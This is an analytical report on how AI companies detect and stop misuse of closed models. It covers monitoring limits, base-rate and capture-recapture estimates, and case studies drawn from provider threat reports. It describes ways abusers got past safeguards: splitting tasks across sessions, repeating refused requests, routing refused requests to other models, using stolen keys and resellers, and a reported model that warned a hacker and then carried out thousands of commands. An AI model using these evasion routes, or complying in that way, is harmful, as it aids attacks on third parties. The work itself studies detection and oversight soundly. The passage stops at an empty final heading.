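# How well AI companies detect misuse of their closed models: evidence, incidents and critiques

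## What a provider can see, and how detection would be measured

AI companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run their strongest models on their own servers. Users reach these closed models through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model. Every request therefore passes through machines the provider controls. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download a copy and run it without sending requests through the developer's machines.

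A common argument about safety rests on that difference. Some people use AI models for fraud, computer break-ins or planning violence. A provider with visibility, meaning the ability to observe who uses its model and for what, can catch some of them and cut them off. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists the inability to monitor downloadable models, and the weaker power to revoke access, among developers' motives for keeping models closed. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) agree in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, even though some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. They write that once the weights are out, developers can no longer monitor deployments, spot patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source, and they conclude that closed models can tolerate higher risk thresholds. They also note that an API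 provider still has only a narrow view of what customers do with a model. The strength of the safety argument depends on how narrow that view is.

### From a request to a prevented harm

Being able to see a request prevents harm only if the provider records it, a classifier or investigator recognises it as misuse, the company then acts, and the user fails to get the same help elsewhere.

Recording how a model is used is easier than detecting misuse. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these can include prompts, responses and classifier outputs.

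Detection starts with misuse classifiers, automated systems that label requests or answers as likely abuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of Claude models, each prompted or fine-tuned to spot one kind of violation during the conversation. To find abuse that no single exchange reveals, Anthropic summarises interactions and analyses the summaries for account-level signs of misuse. Its investigators also look for unusual spikes in activity, compare internal data with outside threat reports and monitor hacker forums.

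When Anthropic suspects misuse, it can steer Claude's answer with added instructions, stop the answer, warn the user or close the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that an automated system flags conversations for suspected violence and trained staff then read them in context. If the staff find a bannable offence, the company revokes the user's access, and it may also close their other accounts and try to block new ones. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

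A provider mostly cannot see what a user does after a ban. The user may return through another account or an intermediary (re-entry), or move the work to another provider's model or an open-weight one (displacement). In either case, the provider can truthfully record a ban that prevented nothing. The model may also have given the important help before anyone noticed the misuse.

Tests of safeguards often cover only part of this sequence. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a template for arguing that a model is safe to deploy, calls for hired attackers to try to get past the safeguards, but leaves account bans and identity checks to a separate evaluation. A model could therefore do very well in the attackers' exercise even if its provider was slow to ban accounts.

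### Where the view is blocked

For privacy, some customers use zero data retention, under which a provider does not store their prompts and answers after processing a request. Automated checks still run, but according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the existing ones judge each interaction alone, while some serious risks show up only across several. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required 30 days of storage for the company's most capable models, even for organisations that had zero retention. Anthropic argued that classifiers can detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by comparing many requests. Companies such as Microsoft restricted their internal use of the models in response, and Anthropic dropped the requirement within three months, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement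 for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

Both companies now offer a compromise in which automated systems look for patterns in stored traffic that the provider's staff cannot read. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's system sends its alerts to the customer, and Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that they contain neither prompts nor responses. Anthropic acknowledges in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that human reviewers remain useful because they can tell real misuse from false alarms. Under this design, those reviewers work for the customer. This seems sensible for a bank with a rogue employee or a stolen password, but it is much weaker when the customer is the abuser. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate.

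Developers see even less when customers use their models through an intermediary. When customers use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon stores the retained traffic, has its own staff review flagged items and does not pass the content to Anthropic, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Amazon is at least an accountable company with a monitoring programme, whereas most of the 17 unofficial resellers identified by *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) had no verifiable identity. The paper found them through 187 research papers that had used their services, mostly by authors in places such as China where access to some closed models is restricted. A developer would see the reseller's account and a mixed stream of requests, with no way to tell one customer from another. Stolen API keys cause similar confusion because the thief's requests arrive under a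 legitimate customer's name. Anthropic says it can hardly detect stolen keys without watching for abnormal traffic.

Misuse can also be spread over many sessions that each look harmless. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder this makes detection in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They built test questions in biology and cybersecurity that well-guarded models refuse and weak models cannot answer, and had an attacking model break them into innocuous-looking parts. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An off-the-shelf classifier scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse) and 0.60 on the divided tasks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

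Brown and colleagues raised a larger classifier's score from 0.71 to 0.86 by giving it the most suspicious prompts from a user's whole history, but a smaller classifier gained only 0.03. Precision still fell as harmless requests made up more of a user's traffic. These classifiers were openly available, and the companies' own may well be better. But the method also assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's queries to one stable account, which it can't do when people use resellers, stolen keys or multiple accounts.

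### What one would want to measure

The detection rate, which statisticians call recall, is the share of all actual misuse that the provider catches. A false positive is legitimate use that the provider wrongly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of all legitimate use that is flagged. Precision is the share of flagged use that is actually misuse. People often confuse these measures, but a classifier can have a high detection rate and low precision at the same time.

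Detection lag is the time between the first misuse and the provider's action against it, including any time before the provider notices the misuse. The example safety case assumes that developers correct a deployment within about a month of identifying a rising risk, but if a campaign had already run unnoticed for six months, its lag would be about seven months. Re-entry (the share of banned users who come back) and displacement (the share who carry on elsewhere) need separate measures. A provider can make only a poor estimate of re-entry from its own records, because it counts only the returning users it recognises. It would need evidence from other companies or the police to measure displacement.

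### Why most flags would be wrong

Because misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier can have low precision, meaning that few of the accounts it flags are malicious. If a provider had 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 were malicious, a classifier that caught 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest would flag 900 malicious accounts and about 100,000 legitimate ones. Its precision would be about 0.9%.

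| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 99,999 | 100,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 99,899,001 | 99,899,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 100,000,000 |

Of about 100,900 flags, 900 are right. That is 0.9%, or one in 112.

Even if the classifier caught all 1,000 malicious accounts, precision would rise only to 1%. For half the flags to be correct, the provider would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.0009%, roughly a hundredth of what it was. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson made the same argument about systems that watch computer networks for break-ins, where under reasonable assumptions the false alarm rate is what limits performance.

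The problem is hard to see in laboratory tests, which usually use similar numbers of harmful and harmless cases. With 1,000 of each, the invented classifier would correctly flag 900 harmful cases and wrongly flag one harmless case, a precision of 99.9%. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-moderation service, warns that precision on a balanced set overstates precision in deployment, so it also reports what precision would be if 1%, 5% or 10% of messages were harmful. Even 1% is a thousand times the share of malicious accounts in the example.

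Someone therefore has to separate the true flags from the false ones. At ten minutes each, reviewing the example's flags once takes about 16,800 hours, or more than eight years of one person's working time. A large company can do that once, but if the same number arrives every month, it needs about a hundred full-time reviewers. A second automated check would help. If it passes 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, reviewers receive 810 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, which is manageable, but the detection rate drops from 90% to 81%. The 1% is also optimistic, because the harmless accounts that one classifier wrongly flags are the most likely to be wrongly flagged by another.

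Hate-speech moderation offers a parallel. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, reached high recall only at very low precision, mainly because merely offensive posts look much like hateful ones, just as a security researcher's questions presumably look much like an intruder's. Human review capacity then became the limit on moderation. Still, the study estimated that if AI chose which posts people reviewed, platforms could prevent most engagement with hate speech for less than the maximum regulatory fines.

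Reviewing flagged accounts also intrudes on privacy. In the example, reviewers who open every flagged account read the conversations of about 100,000 innocent people to find 900 guilty ones. If the company bans flagged accounts automatically instead, it locks those 100,000 people out. Providers can accept many more false positives where the consequence is mild. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's figure that Fable 5's safeguards hand requests to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. That figure counts sessions rather than accounts, so it is only loosely comparable with the invented 0.1%, but no company could ban or investigate people at a rate anywhere near 5%.

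### Estimating the cases nobody caught

Companies publish how many accounts they ban; Anthropic (2026), for example, reports 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. A detection rate can't be calculated from such a count, which provides at most the numerator. A thousand bans could be nearly all the misuse on a service or a hundredth of it. Changes in the count over time are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, and that the criteria for detecting and reporting them may change.

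Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they ask how many cases of a disease went unreported, and they have a partial answer. Capture-recapture estimation compares two lists of cases from separate sources. If one source found n1 cases, the other found n2, and m cases appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = (n1 × n2) / m

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a provider caught 900 cases of misuse in a year, and that outsiders such as security firms and journalists found 50, of which the provider had already caught 30. If the outsiders' cases are treated as a sample of all misuse, the provider's detection rate is presumably 30 / 50, or 60%. The estimated total is then N = (900 × 50) / 30 = 1,500 cases. The two sources together found 920 of these, which leaves an estimated 580 that neither found.

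The estimate is rough because the overlap is so small. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version of the formula that corrects for small samples and includes a margin of error. Here it gives a total of about 1,480, with a 95% interval from roughly 1,165 to 1,800, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 50% to 77%.

That interval accounts only for chance. The larger worry is that the estimate assumes the sources are independent. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* explains this assumption for death records: reporting to one source does not influence the chance of a report to the other. Misuse of AI models probably violates it for at least two reasons. One is that cases can pass from one list to the other. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* names intelligence partners and open sources among the ways the company finds misuse, and says that it shares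 its own findings with partners and the public. Suppose that 15 of the 30 shared cases reached the provider as tips from the outsiders. The provider then found only 15 of the outsiders' 50 cases on its own, so its unaided detection rate is 30% instead of 60%.

The other reason is that every observer is more likely to find the conspicuous cases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a harm reaches a public database only if someone detects it, attributes it to AI, records it and reports it. Dramatic cases with vocal, English-speaking victims are the most likely to get there, and a provider's investigators may well notice the same ones. Disease registers have the same problem. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that severe cases are more likely to reach the authorities.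 This kind of overlap makes the estimated total too small, so surveillance looks more complete than it is.

Other factors would make the estimated detection rate too low. When a provider stops an attack early, there is no victim for outsiders to find, so the case never appears on their list. Cases are also hard to match when the provider knows an account and the outsider knows a fraudulent website. If 5 of the 30 true matches went unrecognised, the estimate would rise to 1,800 cases and the detection rate would fall to 50%. Still, the tips and the shared attention to conspicuous cases seem likely to matter more, at least for the kinds of misuse that make the news. If so, 60% would be closer to an upper limit than to a middle estimate.

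*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because two lists alone cannot show whether they depend on each other. Dependence can make a large difference to the estimate. In *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity*, three pairings of sources gave estimates of 958, 814 and 766 for the same group of breast cancer patients. The researchers traced the discrepancy to two dependent sources, pooled them and arrived at about 803. To do the same for AI misuse, a provider would have to let someone match its case list against those of, for example, a security firm and a police force. The lists would need to share one definition of a case, and there would need to be a record of who had tipped off whom.

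## What the companies' takedown reports show

Matching a provider's cases against those found by outsiders would require the provider's full list, but companies publish only a selection. In their threat reports, they describe misuse that they found and acted against, usually in case studies that end with banned accounts. OpenAI has published such reports since February 2024, and Anthropic issued them in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. These reports give detailed accounts of what abusers do with the models, but much less information about how quickly the companies catch abusers or how many they miss.

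### Old schemes, new tools

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, or about two a month. They included scam operations, hackers and covert propagandists. Most had added ChatGPT to work they were already doing. "It's new tools to do the same old job," Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in WPTV's *Evolution not revolution*.

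OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given hackers new offensive capabilities, and wrote that the models consistently refused openly malicious requests. The hackers mostly got help with "gray zone" tasks, such as translating text or modifying code, which are innocent in most contexts. This finding is based on the cases OpenAI caught and may not hold for all misuse. Investigators can recognise a phishing gang on ChatGPT partly by its resemblance to other phishing gangs, so someone who used AI for a new kind of crime would be harder to spot.

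OpenAI also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. That ratio requires an estimate of how much scamming happens on the service. Outsiders would need the same estimate to calculate a detection rate, but the report's summary gives the ratio without the counts behind it. If OpenAI misses many scams, the true ratio is lower.

A refusal doesn't necessarily stop a project. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other status reports mentioned locally run Chinese models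 such as DeepSeek and Qwen. The refusal did not lead to a prompt ban, since the account was evidently still open two weeks later, but the user's continued access let OpenAI see a much larger operation.

The campaign seems to have achieved little, since the YouTube videos that OpenAI traced to it had single-digit view counts. In another case in the same report, a user linked to a Russian propaganda network generated seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and was posted by an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular, from an account with 827 followers, had 57 views. The harm depended mostly on who posted the text, which a provider can't learn from its own servers.

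Estimates of the damage from scams are even weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that combined fake romances, bogus investments and impersonation of the police. The scammers' messages suggested hundreds of targets, some of whom had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI deserves credit for acting on the lead and disclosing it, but the case is poor evidence that the company would have found the network by itself.

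### The study of 832 banned accounts

Case studies can't establish a trend, because a company may choose different kinds of cases each time. Anthropic has tried to measure trends more systematically. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The team chose accounts that the company had enough detail about to identify the user's techniques, so they are not a random sample of the banned accounts.

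For each account, the team summarised the activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations. Malware development was among the most common uses, with 560 accounts. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network.

The team then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on ratings of the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add them, so that someone who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score. This seems sensible for deciding which accounts deserve attention, but Guru and colleagues point out that a higher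 score does not mean an attack was more likely to succeed.

The share of the accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. According to the study, this is a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though better detection may have contributed to the increase.

That concession matters because a change in detection could produce the whole increase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators documented 400 accounts in the first half, of which 134 (33.5%) were medium risk or higher. In the second half they again found 134 such accounts, but they had become better at concentrating on serious cases and documented only 105 low-risk ones. The share would then be 134 / 239, or 56.1%, although the number of dangerous actors had not changed.

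The scoring also draws partly on Anthropic's own safety classifiers, so a change in the classifiers could change both the scores and which accounts are selected. If many accounts score close to the boundary between low and medium risk, a small shift in scores would move a large share of them across it.

The best evidence for a real change is in the techniques attackers used. In the second half of the study, they used Claude more for work inside networks they had already entered. Searches for valid accounts rose by 8.9% and automated theft of data by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. Improved detection would not obviously produce that pattern, but it might appear if investigators had become more interested in serious intrusions. The shifts are also small compared with the jump in the risk scores. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, and the most common techniques hardly changed.

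Guru and colleagues tested whether their results depended on their ratings of technical skill. When they removed those ratings, the accounts stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96. This makes the ranking within the 832 accounts more credible, but it can't show whether those accounts resemble the ones that Anthropic banned and left out, or the ones it never found.

Some of the rise is probably real, then, but its reported size is unreliable. The short version, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), gives the jump from 33% to 56% but leaves out the caveat about detection.

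### Where the safeguards failed

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The seven subject areas are cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training one model on another's answers). Anthropic warns that the cases are the most notable and novel rather than typical misuse. The mix of cases supports this, with six on weapons and only one on fraud, which is presumably far more common.

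Anthropic is unusually frank about failures in this report. An Iranian user with free accounts in 16 separate organisations worked on malware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but Anthropic writes that its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller pieces across later sessions. It gives no refusal rate for those pieces, though most of the practical help presumably came from them. The weaker performance on split work is consistent with Brown and colleagues' laboratory tests of divided tasks.

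Anthropic reports similar lapses in other cases. Among accounts it linked to Chinese security agencies, one user got past a refusal by asking again, and another got help over many sessions without intervention. A weapons group in Yemen had many, but not all, of its requests blocked.

In the fraud case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, so no single conversation revealed the deception. Anthropic says it often catches accounts like these through general checks for account abuse, because most of them came from known networks of resellers. A ban based on those checks can remove a scammer without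 the company learning about the scam.

These admissions make the reports more credible, since a company interested only in advertising its safeguards would have left them out. They also show that refusal rates can be misleading, because the nine-in-ten figure applies to people who state their purpose openly, which the more capable abusers mostly don't do.

### Few cases on the strongest models

According to Anthropic, only one misuse case in the September report, a distillation case, involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, the most capable it offers. The others involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

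Anthropic attributes the lack of cyber cases to the stronger safeguards on these models, which seem to have diverted some people. Researchers at Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, and Anthropic says they gave up after the safeguards degraded their results. They then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker. In one of the biology cases, the classifiers on the stronger models limited a researcher to the weakest models.

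However, the lack of cases could have other explanations. Anthropic released Fable 5 partway through the period, so abusers had less time to use it and investigators had less time to find them. Mythos 5 is not available to the general public, so far fewer people could misuse it. The people who get past the strongest safeguards are also likely to be the most skilled at avoiding detection. And because Fable's safeguards can redirect a suspicious request to a weaker model, it is unclear whether Anthropic would record an attempted misuse of Fable under Fable or under the weaker model.

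Prevention probably explains part of the result. To find out how much, Anthropic would need to publish the number of blocked attempts on each model and have outsiders look for misuse that its systems missed. A model may have no cases on the list Anthropic selected either because nobody misused it or because nobody noticed the misuse.

### Distillation on a large scale

The largest volumes in these reports concern distillation. Developers often distil their own models legitimately, but Anthropic objects to covert, large-scale copying by other companies. OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts. The September report attributes campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gives volumes for five. The daily averages below are each volume divided by the number of days, counting all 92 days from May to July for Alibaba and Moonshot.

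| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic calls Alibaba's campaign the largest it has measured. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Even at that rate, the campaign's 151 million exchanges would have taken at least 50 days, so Anthropic did not stop it quickly. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic does not date the ban, so readers can't tell how many of the exchanges took place after Anthropic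 had recognised the campaign.

Anthropic could evidently measure the traffic and trace it to a company, but stopping it was much harder. A few thousand accounts carried an enormous volume of traffic, yet banning them would barely change Anthropic's total number of bans.

It is debatable whether distillation belongs in the same report as espionage and fraud. Anthropic argues that a copied model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, which is a legitimate safety concern. But the accused companies also compete with Anthropic, and copying would hurt its business even if it were safe. Outsiders therefore have more reason than usual to want independent evidence, but Anthropic owns the logs that would show whether its accusations are true.

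### How far outsiders can check the reports

The companies choose which cases to publish, and they rarely say how long the misuse ran before they detected it, though a reader can sometimes work out a minimum. In one case in the September report, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. On 11 September 2025, several of the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards, so it acted at least eleven weeks later. Anthropic writes that it disrupted the operation "early", which is fair if it means before the sites had built a real audience.

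In another case, the delay probably mattered more. A former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to produce articles, and amplified fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the 28 September 2025 election. According to the report's dates, Anthropic removed the account at least two months after the vote.

The risk of helping abusers avoid detection is a good reason for companies to withhold particular signals, but a much weaker reason to withhold the median lag over a year's cases or the share of cases that began with an outside tip. In its September report, Anthropic discloses how it found each of the nine influence operations it describes. Two began with tips, one from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner and one from OpenAI, and the company credits its own detections or investigations for the other seven. Nine selected cases are too few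 to estimate how often cases begin with outside tips, but the same disclosure for every case would be quite informative.

When a company says it "disrupted" a project, it may have ended only its own part in it. In the section on weapons, Anthropic defines the word as banning every account it could link to the actor, which it says shut down the whole operation. But it also writes that the Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude. A surveillance system that a consultant built for Mali's intelligence service also kept running on local models after the ban.

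Some critics suspect that companies use these reports to serve their own interests. The clearest example is OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), which describes two cases. In one, accounts that probably originated in China used ChatGPT to write posts blaming data centres for rising electricity prices. The other involved posts against American tariffs and technology policy, and OpenAI linked it to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI needs data centres, and many Americans object to them for reasons unrelated to China. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the findings to fuel claims by Republicans and supporters of AI that foreigners were meddling in the debate. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel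 US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that the report echoed recent rhetoric from others in the tech industry. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* more dismissively summed up the campaign's output as "a lot of bad AI political cartoons".

In OpenAI's defence, the company states clearly in its report that the campaigns failed. It puts them in the lowest of six categories for reach and says that most posts drew little or no engagement. It also describes public concern about energy prices as genuine. The objection is therefore more to OpenAI's decision to give two ineffective campaigns their own report than to the facts in it. The accusations about leaked data are also a weak example of what a provider can see, because OpenAI found no sign that its models had written them. It identified the accounts that posted them from public activity on X, which an outside researcher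 could also have done.

Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that safe access to advanced models requires data retention and checks on users' identities. It has an interest in this conclusion because it has pursued both policies commercially, and some of its customers resisted data retention. The conclusion may be right, but the company chose the cases that support it.

The September report includes technical indicators, such as web domains, network addresses and malware names, that security firms can compare with their own records. Some of the report also matches earlier outside work. In July 2026, Microsoft had described the same attacks on hotel Wi-Fi, and in 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories had documented one of the surveillance vendors. But Anthropic withholds the institutions, countries and most other details of the biology cases, because the people involved are working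 scientists whom it does not accuse of intending harm.

Indicators can confirm that a malicious website existed and suggest who ran it, but they can't show whether the operator used Claude or how much difference Claude made. Text is somewhat easier to check because investigators can match a model's output to a published post, as OpenAI did with the Russian tweets. But only the provider has the output, so outsiders have to trust the provider's account of it.

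## Cases followed from first misuse to outcome

Threat reports usually end with the company banning the user. Judging what the ban achieved also requires knowing when the misuse began, who noticed it, what harm the user had already done and what the user did next. Anthropic is the main source for most of the cases here, and its accounts often leave one of these questions unanswered. The public knows more about the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada, because plaintiffs, journalists and governments have pressed OpenAI for details.

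### A researcher kept on weaker models

In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher outside the United States was using Claude to plan experiments on highly pathogenic bird flu. This work can help scientists recognise dangerous natural strains early, but it can also produce a virus more likely to cause a pandemic. The researcher seemed to have a credible institutional position and was in a region where Anthropic does not offer its service. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude.

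All of those exchanges used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, both in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic credits the biological classifiers on its stronger models with keeping the exchanges on these weaker ones. It estimates that Claude gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and that a stronger model would have helped substantially more. The research plan was still at a very early stage when Anthropic banned the account.

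This case had the best outcome of the cases here, but it was only a partial success. The regional restriction failed, the work went on for weeks, and "clerical" seems to understate help with designing a study. It's also not certain that the classifiers were responsible for the outcome. Anthropic does not report how often the researcher tried a stronger model and was blocked. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the researcher moved to Haiku 4.5, which fits Anthropic's explanation but also a preference for cheap models.

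Classifiers also restrict users only on the subjects they cover. In another of Anthropic's cases, a reseller's customer used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The draft took about an hour, and the classifiers did not block it.

### Stopped after the break-ins

The best-known case of AI-assisted espionage is a campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it that November, attributing it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had Claude do most of the hacking, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic spent about ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. By then the group had broken into a small number of its targets.

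Ten days is a fairly quick response to a complicated operation. But Anthropic's account begins with the detection, so it is unknown how long the operation ran before then. The bans also did not stop the method from spreading. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it investigated was using the method, and that anyone could download software reproducing much of the setup.

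Misuse is harder to stop when the abuser has no account to ban, as in a second campaign, from the spring of 2026. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. According to Anthropic, the hacktivist ran the campaign alone for a month, using only API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the attacker's requests were mixed in with the customers' own. A provider can disable a stolen key, but that also cuts off the customer who owns it, and this attacker had built a tool to find more.

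The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. The stolen material included records of party donors and members, student applications, some from minors, and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. The attacker then combined it with data from earlier breaches and published a search service on the dark web, where anyone could look up people affiliated with the targeted political movement by name. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity, though cutting off access to Claude could not make the stolen records private again. It does not say how or when it first noticed the activity.

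A month may not be unusual for this kind of misuse. Anthropic also reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, took an AI key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others.

### Users who carried on after a ban

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's biological classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed work at a military research institute to alter a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The classifier blocked every exchange related to the request, so a company that counted only blocked requests would have recorded a complete success. Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life-sciences researchers covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Many of the researchers were virologists with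 links to civilian or military institutions.

The platform used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content of its traffic. When Claude refused a sensitive request, the platform could send it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities what it had found.

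The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered under new identities, while the platform's customers kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. The operator also changed the platform to send biology requests straight to more permissive models, and Claude wrote much of the code for this. The research on the virus also advanced, with Claude giving editorial help on the results. Anthropic says it is still banning accounts it connects with the platform.

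This case therefore includes both re-entry and displacement, even though the original classifier worked. The ban may have taught the operator which requests to keep away from Claude. If so, Anthropic would now see fewer alarming requests from the platform even though the research behind them had not declined. Sharing the findings with other companies was probably more useful than the ban, but only if the companies whose models received the diverted requests acted on those findings.

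The ban also came too late in Mali, where a consultant, probably based in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Anthropic says the system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It can produce a dossier on any phone number without requiring a court order, although Malian law requires one for certain records. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented detentions and abductions of opposition figures, journalists and activists by Malian security services. Anthropic does not link any particular abduction to the system.

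Anthropic banned the consultant during the first seven months of 2026, which stopped the design work. The finished system continued to operate because it runs on the customer's own computers with local models. This differs from ordinary displacement, because the consultant had relied on Claude to build the system, but the intelligence service did not need Claude to run it. An earlier ban might have made a difference, but each engineering request would have had to look suspicious before the whole system existed.

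### Outsiders who noticed first

Anthropic confirms that it learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only because someone else had seen its effects. A Russian-speaking operative in Bangui used Claude to produce daily material for a local radio station, along with staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Claude refused a request to name real people as militants, which was meant to provoke the security forces into acting against them. But most of the material looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist.

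Investigators at All Eyes on Wagner had traced the station's funding to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Their tip led Anthropic to start an internal review and remove the account. The operation had a regular FM broadcast, whereas most of the influence operations in the same report attracted little or no genuine engagement. Its audience made it more harmful and presumably easier for outsiders to find. Anthropic could see the scripts, but it needed the investigators' knowledge of who controlled the station to understand what the scripts were for.

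The other example is a much larger theft. *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that an unknown hacker began using Claude against Mexican government agencies in December 2025 and stole a large quantity of tax and voter records. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, made the attack public in February 2026. According to the news report quoted in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* (Schneier, 2026), Claude at first warned the hacker about malicious intent, but later complied and executed thousands of commands on government networks.

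An Anthropic representative confirmed that the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. This is good evidence that the misuse took place, though the details of its scale come from Gambit. It also suggests that Gambit noticed first, but Anthropic could have already known about some of the activity. The February coverage describes about a month of activity, but VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* cites a later Gambit report that the campaign ran for about seven weeks, from late December to mid-February, and also used an OpenAI model.

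### Tumbler Ridge

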